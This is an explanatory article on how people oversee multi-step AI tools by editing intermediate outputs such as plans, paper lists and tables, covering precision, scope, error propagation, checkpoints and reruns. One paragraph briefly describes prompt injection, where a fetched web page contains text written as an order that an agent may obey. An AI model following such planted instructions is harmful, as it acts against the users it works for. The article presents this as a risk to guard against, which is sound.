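# Human control of AI tools by editing intermediate outputs: precision, scope and over-reliance

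## What does it mean to edit an AI system's intermediate outputs?

Many AI tools carry out a task in several steps, and some let a person change the output of one step before the next step uses it. In a literature review, for example, a researcher types a question, and the system searches for papers, screens them for relevance, fills a table with facts from the papers that pass, and writes a summary from the table. In an ordinary chat window, she would mostly see the summary, and if it were wrong she would write another message. A tool built for editing lets her open the search results, the list of accepted papers, the table or the summary, remove a paper or correct a number, and run the later steps again on the corrected version.

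Elicit, a commercial research assistant, follows much the same sequence. It first searches for up to 1,000 papers, then screens each one against written criteria, extracts data to fill the table, and writes a report, by default from the 80 papers with the highest screening scores. At the screening stage, the user can open a single paper and overrule the software's decision to include or exclude it.

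An intermediate output is anything an AI system produces on the way to its final result and that later steps use. The search results, the accepted papers and the table are intermediate outputs, but the summary is not, because no step follows it. A step's downstream steps are those that use its output, directly or through other steps, so extraction and summary are both downstream of screening. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a search engine. Elicit is an agent only in a loose sense, because its stages come in a fixed order. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document editor for scientists whose agent fits the definition better, because it proposes the steps itself. Its plan is also an intermediate output, and the user can rewrite it like any bulleted list.

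A direct edit is a change that a person makes to an intermediate output itself and that the software applies exactly as made. Prompt-based control means steering by written instructions, which the model interprets and carries out. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, put the difference into formulas. In slightly simplified notation, with P₀ for the current plan and P′ for the new one:

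- direct edit: P′ = apply(P₀, edit)
- global instruction: P′ = planner(P₀, text)
- targeted instruction: P′ = planner(S₀, text) ⊕ (P₀ ∖ S₀)

In the first line, "apply" is ordinary software with no language model in it, and the same edit always gives the same result. In the second, "planner" is a language model that reads the old plan and the user's message and writes a new plan, any part of which may differ from the old one. The third line is a compromise in which the user selects a part of the plan, S₀, and the model rewrites only that part. The software then joins (⊕) the new part to the rest of the plan, which doesn't change.

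These can be compared by their precision and scope. Precision is how closely the actual change matches the intended one, with nothing else altered. If the researcher wants to remove one paper and only that paper disappears, precision is perfect. It is lower if she asks for this in words and the model also drops a similar-looking paper. Scope is how far a change reaches: one step, the steps after it, the whole run, or later runs as well. (He et al. use "scope" more narrowly, for whether an instruction applies to the whole plan or to a selected part.) A deletion can be perfectly precise but have very little scope, for instance if the summary already exists and nobody runs that step again.

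Both routes count as control under the definition in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers. The review distinguishes agency, the intention to start something and direct it towards a goal, from control, the commands and manipulations a person uses to carry out that intention. A user who can edit an AI system's outputs may still over-rely on it, which means accepting its output when it is wrong or unsuited to their purpose, for example because they don't notice the bad paper.

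### Approving, instructing and editing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least four different acts. Suppose the screening step returns forty papers, two of which are off topic.

The researcher can approve the list, in which case the run continues with all forty papers, whether or not she read it. She can instruct the model to redo the step, for example by telling it to leave out studies of children. The model screens the papers again and returns a new list, which may or may not match the old one with the two papers removed. She can edit the output by removing the two papers herself. Or she can wait for the summary and edit the final result, cutting the sentences that rest on the two papers. The text is then correct, but both papers are still in the table, any average the system calculated from it still includes them, and a new summary would bring the sentences back.

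Developer software already separates most of these. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes a pause just before the agent uses a tool, when a person can approve, edit, reject or respond. In LangChain's example, an agent is about to send an email, and the person can approve the draft as written or change the recipient. Rejecting stops the action and returns the person's feedback to the model as an instruction. When the person responds, they type the answer that the tool would have given, and the model receives it as a successful result. The documentation therefore warns developers not to use "respond" for refusals, since the model would receive a typed "no, don't" as if the tool had run.

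A system may let its user edit some intermediate outputs but only approve or refuse others. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code for its user. Before the prototype uploads a file, which its developers class as an irreversible action, the user can only approve or refuse. When it proposes a plan, the user can accept it, ask in writing for a different one, or change the steps by hand in a plan editor.

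Editing and instructing are not always easy to tell apart. When a Magentic-UI user changes a plan by hand, the lead agent uses the changed plan and any comments to generate an updated plan for the user to review. By the strict definition this is not quite a direct edit, because a model writes the updated plan even though the user typed the exact words she wanted. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents PISTA, a tool in which the user picks one step of an agent's spreadsheet work and writes an instruction for that step alone. This looks like an edit because only the chosen step changes, but it is a targeted instruction because the agent decides how to carry it out.

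### Delete, add, change, reuse

Deleting is the simplest operation. In Feng and colleagues' walkthrough, a fictional researcher opens the results of a paper search and removes a couple of papers that are too old and from a less relevant venue.

Adding a paper is harder for the researcher than removing one, because she may notice an irrelevant paper on the screen but can't see a missing one. In the walkthrough, she has to remember some papers that a collaborator once recommended, then find them through a search box connected to Semantic Scholar, an academic database, and add them to the list.

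A change replaces something with new content in the same place. The researcher might correct a cell that gives a study 120 participants when the paper reports 210. She might also rewrite the column heading from "participants" to "participants who finished the study". Correcting the cell affects one paper, but rewriting the heading changes what the tool extracts from every paper in the table, so it takes effect only when the extraction step runs again. Elicit allows for this by having users define the columns on a small pilot set of papers before the full extraction.

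Reuse, or repurposing, means taking an intermediate output into another task. It is the only one of the four operations whose scope is designed to include later runs. The researcher could use her list of accepted papers to start a second review with a different question. According to Elicit's announcement of its review workflow, users can export the results of any step as a spreadsheet file and run any step on its own. Magentic-UI can turn the record of a finished task into a stored plan, which the user can edit or attach to a new request. For example, a plan for a structured report on the latest papers about agents can also be used for a report on new model architectures.

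Bigger edits are mostly combinations of these. He and colleagues offer "merge", which combines several connected steps into one while keeping the same inputs and outputs, and "split", which does the reverse for a single step. The user can make either edit by hand or take a hybrid approach, in which the model works out the edit and the software applies it exactly, without using a model.

### What the tools expose, and what later steps do with it

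Cocoa sorts the outputs of its steps into five types (papers, authors, topics, entities and text) and gives the user a suitable way to edit each, such as cards for papers and a text box for prose. By contrast, AGDebugger, which Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, lets developers edit the messages that agents in a team send each other. The developer can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the team carry on from there. There can be many messages to look through. In the two runs studied in the paper, the agents took 71 and 90 messages to reach an answer, which was wrong both times.

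It helps to classify each kind of intermediate output as either an instruction, which tells a later step what to do, or data, which a later step works on.

| Kind of output | Example | How later steps use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of steps, each with a title, details and the agent responsible (Mozannar and colleagues) | As instructions |
| Message between agents | A request to the web-browsing agent, or its reply (Epperson and colleagues) | A request is an instruction, a reply is mostly data |
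| Retrieved sources | Papers from a search (Feng and colleagues) | As data |
| Table | Facts extracted from each paper (Elicit) | Cells are data, column definitions are instructions |
| Code | A script that an agent writes and runs (He and colleagues) | As an instruction to the computer; its output is data |
| Written reasoning | The steps behind an agent's answer (He and colleagues) | As context for later steps, or not at all |
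| Named concepts | A list of topics (Feng and colleagues) | Depends on the next step |

Whether an intermediate output acts as instructions or as data can depend on how the next step uses it. For example, a list of named concepts acts as instructions if the next step searches for papers on each one, but it is closer to data if the next step groups papers that the system has already found. Code also differs from a plan because a computer runs a corrected line of code literally, whereas a model has to interpret a plan written in ordinary sentences.

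Text counts as an intermediate output only if a later step uses it. Written reasoning needs the most care here, because a tool may display reasoning that no later step reads. The agents in AGDebugger, for example, log "thoughts" for the developer, but the software does not send them to the other agents, so rewriting a thought would not affect those agents. An output can also be visible without being editable. He and colleagues let users read an agent's reasoning, search queries and calculations, but the direct edits they describe apply to the plan and to the inputs and outputs of its steps. A tool could in principle also let users edit text that has no effect on anything else.

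People also distinguish instructions from data, but a language model may not. The request, the plan and the retrieved documents can all reach the model as text. A web page that the agent fetched as data may contain a sentence written to look like an order, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, and Mozannar and colleagues count it among the risks of agents that browse the web. Removing a page from the sources can therefore remove instructions as well as facts.

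### From direct manipulation to editable plans

The idea is much older than language models. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman tried to explain why certain programs delighted their users when most software was only grudgingly accepted. He concluded that these programs kept the object of interest visible, made actions quick, reversible and incremental, and let people act on the object itself instead of typing commands. His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel and watches the road, and would not want to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car was. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, a later analysis that credits Shneiderman with the term, adds that a user cannot point at an object that does not exist. For example, the researcher could easily ask a model to delete a paper that is not on her list, but she cannot make that mistake when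 she edits the list herself.

One of Shneiderman's examples was VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program. If column 4 holds the sum of columns 1 to 3, changing a value in any of those three immediately changes column 4. Such an edit already has downstream steps, but its effect is certain because the spreadsheet follows a formula. The effect is no longer certain when a language model carries out the downstream steps.

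By the late 1990s researchers were arguing over whether to improve the interfaces that people manipulate or to build agents that act for them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two. One of its twelve principles is that designers should assume users will often want to complete or refine what an agent has produced. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read an email, guessed the date of the meeting it mentioned and filled in a calendar entry, which the user could correct before saving. When it could not determine the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Users could edit only the final entry, not the steps behind LookOut's guess.

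Language models let users intervene in the middle of the process. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) split a task into a series of prompts, each using the output of earlier ones, and let users edit the text passed between them. Later agents could plan the steps themselves, so the plan became another thing users might want to correct. AGDebugger and Magentic-UI appeared in 2025, followed in 2026 by Cocoa, which borrowed its design from the computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write code in separate cells and can run, check and fix one cell before running the next. Also in 2026, He and colleagues drew the plan as a graph, with an arrow wherever one step uses another's output, and PISTA let users try a change in a second version of the run while keeping the first intact.

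## Why correct an AI system before it has finished?

The simplest way to supervise an AI system is to wait for the result and judge it, since there is then only one output to read instead of five or ten. He and colleagues call this outcome-based supervision and contrast it with process-level supervision, in which a person looks at the intermediate outputs and intervenes along the way. Process-level supervision takes more work, and the separate arguments for it do not always apply together.

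### What an early correction can save

An early error can spread to later steps. *SHIELDA* (2025), which lists ways that agents' workflows go wrong, gives the example of an image detector that mistook a tomato for an apple. The error misled the planner, and no part of the system signalled a failure. In the researcher's literature review, one wrong participant count in the table carries over into the averages and then into the summary.

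To measure how long errors persist, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and mark where the fault entered each one. In the 88 runs from their larger collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it unless somebody changed the text.

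The study has no human labels made with the same protocol to check the model's labels against. Its fault locations fell within one step of an older set of human labels in 59% of cases, but those labels mark something slightly different. Because every run had failed, the study also can't show how often early errors turn out to be harmless, as some do. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model agents that may amplify, weaken or correct an error in a message they receive, and Wang and colleagues found errors that the agents later repaired themselves.

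An error is also easier to see where it arises. The researcher can check a cell that gives 120 participants against a paper that reports 210. In the summary, the same error appears only as an average that is slightly too low, with no other figure to check it against. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* makes this point about spreadsheets.

Tracing a failure back from the end is hard even with good records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed agent runs, and experts marked the step at which each became certain to fail. The best automated method named the right step in 33% of cases, although it had the full record, the correct answer and the means to re-run parts of the task. In one of the three systems, a method that could not re-run anything found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of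 those in the last third, though position made little difference in the other two. These results are for language models, but the experts did not find the task simple either. Their first independent labels reached an agreement of 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

Correcting the system early also preserves the work it got right. If the researcher corrects the table before the system writes the summary, the search and the screening stay as they are. If she instead sends the whole task back with a complaint, the model may change parts that were fine.

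Finally, the person may know something that the system doesn't. He et al. point out that a model's plan can miss the user's intent or a constraint of her field. The researcher might know that two of the accepted papers report on the same patients, although neither paper mentions it. She could have put this in her first request, but she may only think of it when she sees the two titles together. This argument would hold even if the model made no mistakes with the information it had, so better models will probably weaken it less than the other arguments.

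### Ten steps, with and without a reviewer

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right regardless of the others, the probability that the task succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This example is hypothetical, and the steps in real tasks are not independent.

Now add a reviewer who looks at each step before the next one starts. She repairs a share d of the wrong steps, but she also spoils a share f of the right ones, for example by "correcting" a number that she has misread. The chance that a step is right after her review is

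q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

and the whole task succeeds with probability q¹⁰.

| Reviewer | d | f | Each step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.950 | 60% |
| Good, never spoils a step | 0.7 | 0 | 0.985 | 86% |
| Good, with occasional slips | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.966 | 71% |
| Poor, with occasional slips | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.941 | 54% |

If reviewers spoil one correct step in fifty, the good reviewer loses more than half of her gain, and the poor reviewer, who catches one error in five, makes the outcome worse than no review would.

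Review helps only if q is greater than p. Writing that out and subtracting p from both sides leaves (1 − p)d > pf, or

d/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of correct steps for every wrong one. At p = 0.95 it is 19, so to help, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong step as to spoil a right one. At p = 0.99 it is 99. The reviewer has to be more accurate when the system is more reliable, because there are fewer errors to catch and about as many correct steps to spoil. The good reviewer with occasional slips has a ratio of 35. She helps at p = 0.95, but at p = 0.99 she lowers the success rate from 90% to 79%. To help at that level, she would have to spoil fewer than about one correct step in 140.

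Under the same assumptions, keeping the correct steps raises the chance of success. Suppose the system has finished all ten steps and only step 5 is wrong. Starting again gives a 60% chance of success. If she corrects step 5 by hand without making a mistake, and the system re-runs only the five steps after it, the chance is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for unreviewed steps, then tests where its assumption of independence fails. The researchers had models look up a word in a list each turn and add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong totals at a chosen rate. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Correcting step 3 can therefore make step 4 more likely to be right, a benefit that the formula leaves out. But earlier errors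 did not reduce accuracy in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. Since leading models now mostly reason this way, the extra benefit may be small today.

*seqBench* (2025) found a different departure from the formula. Even for the same model and kind of step, p varies with the length of the problem. An error at step 5, for example, is much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one.

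The break-even condition can be very strict when the steps are easy. In a version of the adding task without pauses, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. If those additions were independent, it made roughly one error in 10,000. To break even, a person checking each addition would have to be about 10,000 times more likely to fix an incorrect result than to introduce an error into a correct one.

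One could also try to raise p and do without the reviewer. *LEAD* (2026) notes that larger models are more accurate at each step, but that this alone does not stop errors from compounding. Both *LEAD* and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) recommend breaking the task into smaller steps. That may help the model, but a human reviewer then has more steps to read and fewer errors per step to find.

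### An early test: Iterated Decomposition

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) inspected and repaired reasoning steps in real tasks, mostly questions about papers on randomised controlled trials. They worked at Ought, which was then developing Elicit. Elicit answered such questions in two steps. One model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, then another, text-davinci-002 (now several generations old), answered from the top paragraph alone.

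The developers run a simple program on papers for which they already have the correct answers, and score the output. When an answer is wrong, they open its record in a viewer called ICE to see which step failed. They change that step, for instance by splitting it up, rewriting its prompt or adding examples, then repeat the process with the revised program.

The first version wrongly reported no placebo for 14 trials. The records showed that in every case the ranking step had missed the passage that stated most clearly that there was one. The developers responded by having the model put the question to each paragraph separately and combining the answers. They scored the versions on papers that they had kept back for testing:

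| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

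The method in the last row is the best one from the three rows above it, given examples from the new field. No new program was developed for that row, so the score suggests that some of the repairs carry over to other questions.

Inspection can show developers which step causes errors, which a list of wrong answers alone would not. The clearest example is the question about sticking to the treatment. The first version got 64 of 135 answers wrong, and in 51 of those it wrongly reported that the paper did not mention the matter. All 51 errors came from the ranking step. When the developers supplied the right passages themselves, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so they knew that ranking was the main problem and that the answering step also had faults.

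Developers made the repairs, not end users, and they changed the program rather than the output of a single run. They also had the correct answers throughout, which helps with both d and f in the calculation above, because they knew which outputs were wrong and could test a change on many papers and drop it if it did harm. The researcher working on one review can do neither, so the scores are weak evidence of what she would achieve by editing her own table. They also don't isolate the value of inspection, because no comparison group tried to improve the program using only its final answers.

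Even with these advantages, the repairs seem to have introduced some new errors. On the treatment question, total errors fell from 64 to 40, but answers that the paper did not contain rose from 6 to 12, and 4 answers addressed the wrong question, which had not happened before.

### Correcting a run and training a model

"Process supervision" can refer to different activities. Reppert and colleagues distinguish four reasons for checking a system's steps: to improve the program, to correct errors while a task is running, to decide whether to trust the answer, and to produce feedback for training a model.

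When the researcher removes an off-topic paper at run time, she changes the current review but not the model, which may accept the same paper again next week. In training, people mark individual steps as good or bad, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more of the good ones. This affects every later run but doesn't fix her current review.

Reppert and colleagues report that Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers when training models to solve maths word problems. Feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but it needed more labelling. Because this evidence is about training, it doesn't show that a user who edits one of the model's steps will get a better answer.

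### The case for waiting

Interruptions take time, and the researcher has to stay near the screen between them. In the small study that preceded PISTA, participants found that too many fine-grained steps disrupted their work. *SHIELDA* recommends checks only after critical subtasks, which would mean fewer interruptions, but somebody has to decide in advance which subtasks are critical.

Some final results are also easy to check. Reppert and colleagues accept that people can readily tell good outputs from bad ones for basic question answering, summaries and simple code. When a reliable test exists, it may be better to let the system finish and rerun it if the result fails. In the ten-step illustration, the chance that at least one of three independent, unreviewed runs succeeds is 94%, compared with 86% for one run with a good reviewer who never slips. But the extra runs help only if the test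 can pick out the successful one. Reppert and colleagues give long-range forecasting as a counterexample, because a forecast's quality depends on the assumptions and evidence behind it, and an output can look good without being good.

A model may also reach a good result by a route that the reviewer would not have chosen. Sinha and colleagues note that a realistic task can have several correct plans, so a model may depart from the one it was given and still be right. A reviewer who overrides such a departure spoils a correct step and may never find out. Reppert and colleagues found something similar in their own program. For the placebo question, they had added steps that copied how they themselves read a paper, first identifying the groups in the trial and then asking whether one of them had received a placebo. Their records showed that these steps contributed almost nothing, and that nearly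 all the improvement came from questioning each paragraph separately. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, compared with 98% for the full program, although it scored only 10% when the task was to describe the placebo.

Even when an early correction is worth making, it need not come from a person. Wang and colleagues used a model to annotate failed runs. By its labels, human review could have reached 33% of the failures, while an independent automated judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have reached 74%. The model did not label human review as the most direct remedy for any run. Nobody re-ran the failed tasks with a judge or a reviewer in place, so these figures estimate how many failures each could have reached, not how many it would have fixed.

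## What happens after a person deletes, adds or reuses a step?

When the researcher deletes a paper from the list of accepted papers, the table and the summary still include it until the software updates them. To do that, the software has to identify the later steps that used the list, rerun them and determine what to do with the old results.

### From a saved state to a new version

Software can return to an earlier step only if it has kept a record of the run at that point, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint holds the outputs so far and anything else later steps need, such as the address of the web page an agent has open.

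LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a guide to the LangGraph library for building agents, shows how to edit a step's output in a two-step program. The first step supplies a topic, "socks in the dryer", and the second writes a joke about it. To change the topic, the developer finds the checkpoint between the two steps, replaces the topic with "chickens" and resumes the run. The first step doesn't run again, because LangGraph has already saved its output. The second step runs again with the new topic, and the old joke stays in the history.

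In a tool that does all of this for its user, the sequence is:

1. The software saves its state after each step.
2. It pauses, either at a point set in advance or when the user asks.
3. It shows her the saved output, such as the list of accepted papers.
4. She edits the list, and the software stores the new version.
5. The software marks the steps that used the old list as out of date, which programmers call invalidation.
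6. It runs those steps again on the new list.
7. It keeps the old version as a separate branch, or discards it.

Tools pause at different moments. PISTA, the spreadsheet tool, pauses when the agent changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations together. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an open-source research agent that the user can pause at any time. The pause blocks every call to the language models, so the agent can't continue with the old plan while the user rewrites it.

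Accepting edits without pausing the agent is harder. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten professional designers an agent that worked step by step on a shared canvas in Figma, a design program. The designers wanted to work on the canvas at the same time as the agent, but it couldn't distinguish feedback on its work from the designer's own separate work, and the two came into conflict. The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which interprets what the user means by each change. This lets the designer and agent work at once but brings back some of the guesswork that direct edits are supposed to avoid.

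LangChain warns that the rerun in step 6 repeats every model call and every request to an outside service after the checkpoint, rather than playing back stored results, and that the new responses may be different. This happens even if the user resumes from an old checkpoint without changing anything.

### Which steps are out of date?

A dependency graph is a diagram of steps in which each arrow shows that one step uses another's output. For the literature review, a simple version is:

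search → screening → extraction → summary

The software finds the steps that an edit has made out of date by starting at the edited output and following the arrows in its graph forward. A more detailed graph would show a separate extraction for each paper, with one arrow from the paper to its extraction and another from the extraction to the summary. How much work an edit causes depends on how detailed the graph is.

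Suppose the search finds 40 papers. The system screens them, keeps 12, extracts one table row from each and writes one summary. If each screening, each row and the summary take one model call, the run takes 53 calls. The researcher then learns that a journal has retracted one of the 12 papers, so she deletes it. She also remembers a relevant paper that the search missed, and adds it.

The list again has 12 papers, and 11 of the existing rows are still valid. The software can drop the retracted paper's row without calling a model. It needs one call to extract a row from the added paper and another to write a new summary.

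| What the software runs again | Screenings | Extractions | Summaries | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 12 | 1 | 53 |
| Every step after the edited list | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Only what depends on the two papers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The full rerun takes the most computation and may still not make the correction. The question hasn't changed, so the search will probably return the retracted paper and miss the other one again.

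The middle row of the table shows what happens when the software treats extraction as a single step. Similarly, when a group of steps is nested inside a larger program, LangGraph by default keeps only one checkpoint for the whole group, so a run that resumes from there repeats every step in the group. Developers can turn on separate checkpoints inside the group.

Extracting the 11 good rows again can also make the result worse. Suppose the researcher has checked that all 11 are right. If each new extraction has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is now wrong is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. A rerun could also overwrite corrections she made by hand, for example by restoring 120 participants in a row where she had changed the number to 210.

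Other edits to the same review differ in how much work they require. Correcting a single cell requires only a new summary. Changing a column's definition requires 12 new extractions and a new summary, no matter how detailed the graph is. Changing a screening criterion requires 40 new screenings, an extraction for each newly accepted paper and a new summary.

The two-call update is safe only if the graph shows every dependency. For example, if the model uses earlier rows to keep its wording consistent, each row depends on those before it, and removing the retracted paper could change several later rows. The problem is much worse with agents that work through conversation. As Epperson and colleagues explain, the software saves the agents' messages and includes them in later model calls. Almost any message may then have influenced everything after it, so a tool has to rerun every later step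 to be sure the update is complete.

### When the table answers a second question

Suppose the 12 papers are trials of a phone app for insomnia, and the first question was whether the app improves sleep. The researcher now wants to know how many people drop out of such trials. She could give the model the existing table and the new question, and get a summary with one call.

But the table reflects the choices she made for the first question. She told the system to accept only trials that reported sleep results at the end of treatment. That made sense for a question about sleep, but it excludes any trial that the organisers abandoned because too many participants had left, so a dropout rate based on the remaining trials will probably be too low. She had also changed the "participants" column to count only those who finished the study. Without the number who started, nobody can calculate a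 dropout rate from the table.

The missing starting numbers are easy to notice because the calculation fails. The selection problem is harder to see because the table contains only the 12 of 40 papers that passed screening. To fix it, she has to screen all 40 again with new criteria, which takes 40 calls before any extraction. She may also need a new search if the first one used terms about sleep or is now a year old. Reuse saves much more when the new question suits the same set of papers. If she wanted to know which of the 12 trials paid their participants, she would need 13 calls: 12 to fill a new column and one to write a new summary.

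A copy of the table also isn't automatically linked to the original. If she later deletes another retracted paper from the first review, the second will still include it unless the software tracks the connection or she remembers to make the same change there.

Plans also contain assumptions. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an agent plans to look on Amazon for a user's Surface laptop charger. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it, so she changes the plan. If she saved that plan and attached it to a request for a different laptop's charger, her correction would send the agent to the wrong shop.

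In Magentic-UI, their prototype, a language model writes the saved plan from the record of the finished task, so a correction she made during the task survives only if the model includes it. Users can also turn on automatic retrieval, in which the software finds the most similar saved plan and gives it to the lead agent as a hint. She might then reuse an old choice without deciding to. The researchers left saved plans out of their user study because it was too short to test them, so the study doesn't show how often this causes trouble.

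### Missing inputs and missing records

Deleting or changing a step can leave a later step without something it needs. Feng and colleagues describe a plan in which one step finds a set of papers and the next searches for related ones. If the user edits the first step to list prominent authors instead, the second has no papers to start from. Cocoa, their document editor, detects this, removes the steps that no longer make sense and has the agent propose new ones. The user's edit is exact, but a model rewrites the rest of the plan in response.

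*Plover* (2026) presents one way to keep such rewrites visible, in a tool for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces. When a user's guidance leads to a revised plan, the tool shows the changes as a proposal next to the affected steps instead of silently overwriting the active plan. Participants in an earlier study for the same project had struggled to track how plans changed.

Missing data can be harder to detect than a missing step. If the researcher deletes the "participants" column, a language model that is supposed to give more weight to larger trials may still write a fluent summary that ignores their size, whereas a spreadsheet formula that needed the column would return an error. Cocoa alerts the user when a step fails outright, for instance because it found no papers, but a summary that reads well won't look like a failure.

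In code, undoing one change can also break others. *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor VS Code, gives the example of an agent that makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct. The user can keep the nine and undo the other one. This works well if the changes are independent, but if the wrong change defines a function that the other nine use, undoing it breaks them all.

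When the researcher adds a paper by hand, later steps have the input they need, but the record of where it came from is incomplete. She added this paper from memory, while the other 11 came from a known search and passed written criteria. She can partly fix this by running the added paper through the screening step too, which increases the update from two calls to three.

Some tools keep part of the missing record. When a Cocoa user adds papers, they come from Semantic Scholar with their authors and venue listed. Cocoa also displays a small marker when someone has edited a step's output. ResearStudio has a viewer that shows successive changes to each file. Neither tool records why the user made the change. A deletion without a reason is a problem too, because the next person to run the search may find the retracted paper and put it back.

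Other tools can make the record misleading. When a developer edits the state in LangGraph, the checkpoint lists one of the program's own steps as the source of the new value. In the joke program, the checkpoint records "chickens" as the output of the step that supplies the topic, although that step produced only "socks in the dryer". LangGraph needs this label to determine which step to run next. AGDebugger, Epperson and colleagues' tool for developers, also delivers an edited message to the other agents as an ordinary message from its original sender. This is useful for testing how the agents would have behaved, but anyone who reads the conversation later needs another record to tell the person's words from the agent's.

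### How far an edit reaches in different tools

Wu and colleagues built the differences in reach into the design of AI Chains. One of their examples turns blunt feedback on somebody's presentation into a friendly review. The first step splits the feedback into separate problems, the second suggests improvements for each problem, and the third combines everything into a paragraph. Users can make changes at three levels:

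- They can change the prompt of one step, which leaves the other steps as they are.
- They can change the data that passes between steps, for example by replacing the suggestion "read outlines" with "emphasize main points". This affects every step that uses the data.
- They can add, remove or reconnect steps. The software then redraws the whole chain and resets the defaults, such as each step's instructions.

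Users have to switch to a separate editing mode before making a change at the third level, because such a change can overwrite the chain. They can make the smaller changes in place. The second step has a separate block for each problem, with its own run button, so a user can ask for new suggestions about crowded slides without losing the ones about structure. This avoids redoing the rest, as re-extracting one row out of 12 does.

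Later tools let an agent write the plan, and they differ in how they decide which steps to rerun. Cocoa takes a cautious approach in which the agent automatically reruns the rest of the plan with the new output after the user reruns a step. Users can't run steps out of order, because a later step may rely on an earlier one. Feng and colleagues point out that running cells out of order is a major source of problems in computational notebooks, where the results on the screen may no longer match the code above them.

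Magentic-UI mainly applies changes to upcoming work. It tracks which step of the plan it has reached. At each round, a model judges whether the step is finished and whether the task needs a new plan, which the user must approve. The user can also pause and adjust the upcoming steps, or take over the web browser and do part of the work. Mozannar and colleagues chose to write the plan as a list of ordinary sentences because users can read and edit it easily, although a Python program would be more flexible. However, the list doesn't record which steps depend on others, so when a user changes an output, the software can't identify from the plan alone which later steps used it.

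ResearStudio keeps its plan in a text file with a checkbox for each task. One agent carries out the first unfinished task, and another reviews the result and updates the list. While the run is paused, the user can edit the plan, the code or any data file. Because the first agent only carries out unfinished tasks, correcting a data file doesn't by itself repeat a finished task that used the old version. Either the user or the planning agent has to notice the outdated result and put the task back on the list. Yang and Weng also give the user and the agent equal authority to change any file, so the planning agent could later rewrite a line the user has just corrected.

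| Tool | What the user can edit | What happens to later steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chains | Prompts, data between steps, the chain itself | The user runs them with a button |
| AGDebugger | Messages between agents | All later messages are generated again |
| Cocoa | Plan steps and their outputs | The agent reruns the rest of the plan |
| Magentic-UI | The plan, and the web page in the browser | Upcoming steps follow the revised plan |
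| ResearStudio | The plan, code and data files | The agent continues with the first unfinished task |

None of these rules ensures that a model will act on the edited content when the step runs again.

### Keeping or discarding the old version

AGDebugger saves each agent's state before the agent processes a message. When a developer edits an earlier message, the software restores the agents to that point and starts a new session. Both sessions include the messages from before the edit, and each keeps its own later messages. An overview shows the sessions in parallel columns so the developer can see where they diverge. PISTA also starts a new branch when an edit changes something that later steps depend on.

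In VS Code, "Restore" returns the files and the conversation to an earlier point and removes everything after it. "Fork" starts a second session from that point and leaves the first one intact. If the user edits an earlier message, the agent runs again from there and the new conversation replaces the old one. This keeps the history tidy, but the user can no longer compare the two answers.

Branches make it less risky to try an edit, which matters when the user can't predict its effects. But they require more model calls, because each branch needs its own downstream steps. In the review, trying three different lists of papers means extracting any new rows and writing three summaries. The summaries may also differ for reasons unrelated to the lists. Resuming once from the old checkpoint without an edit would give the researcher some idea of how much the wording varies by chance.

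### Actions that no edit can undo

Restoring a checkpoint changes the software's record but can't undo the agent's effects elsewhere. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has sent an email. The developer can return to the moment before and rewrite the message, but the recipient still has the first one. Yang and Weng claim that every action in ResearStudio is reversible. This is plausible for files in its workspace, which the user can roll back with one click. But the agent can also run terminal commands and request pages from outside servers, and rolling back the files would not undo those requests.

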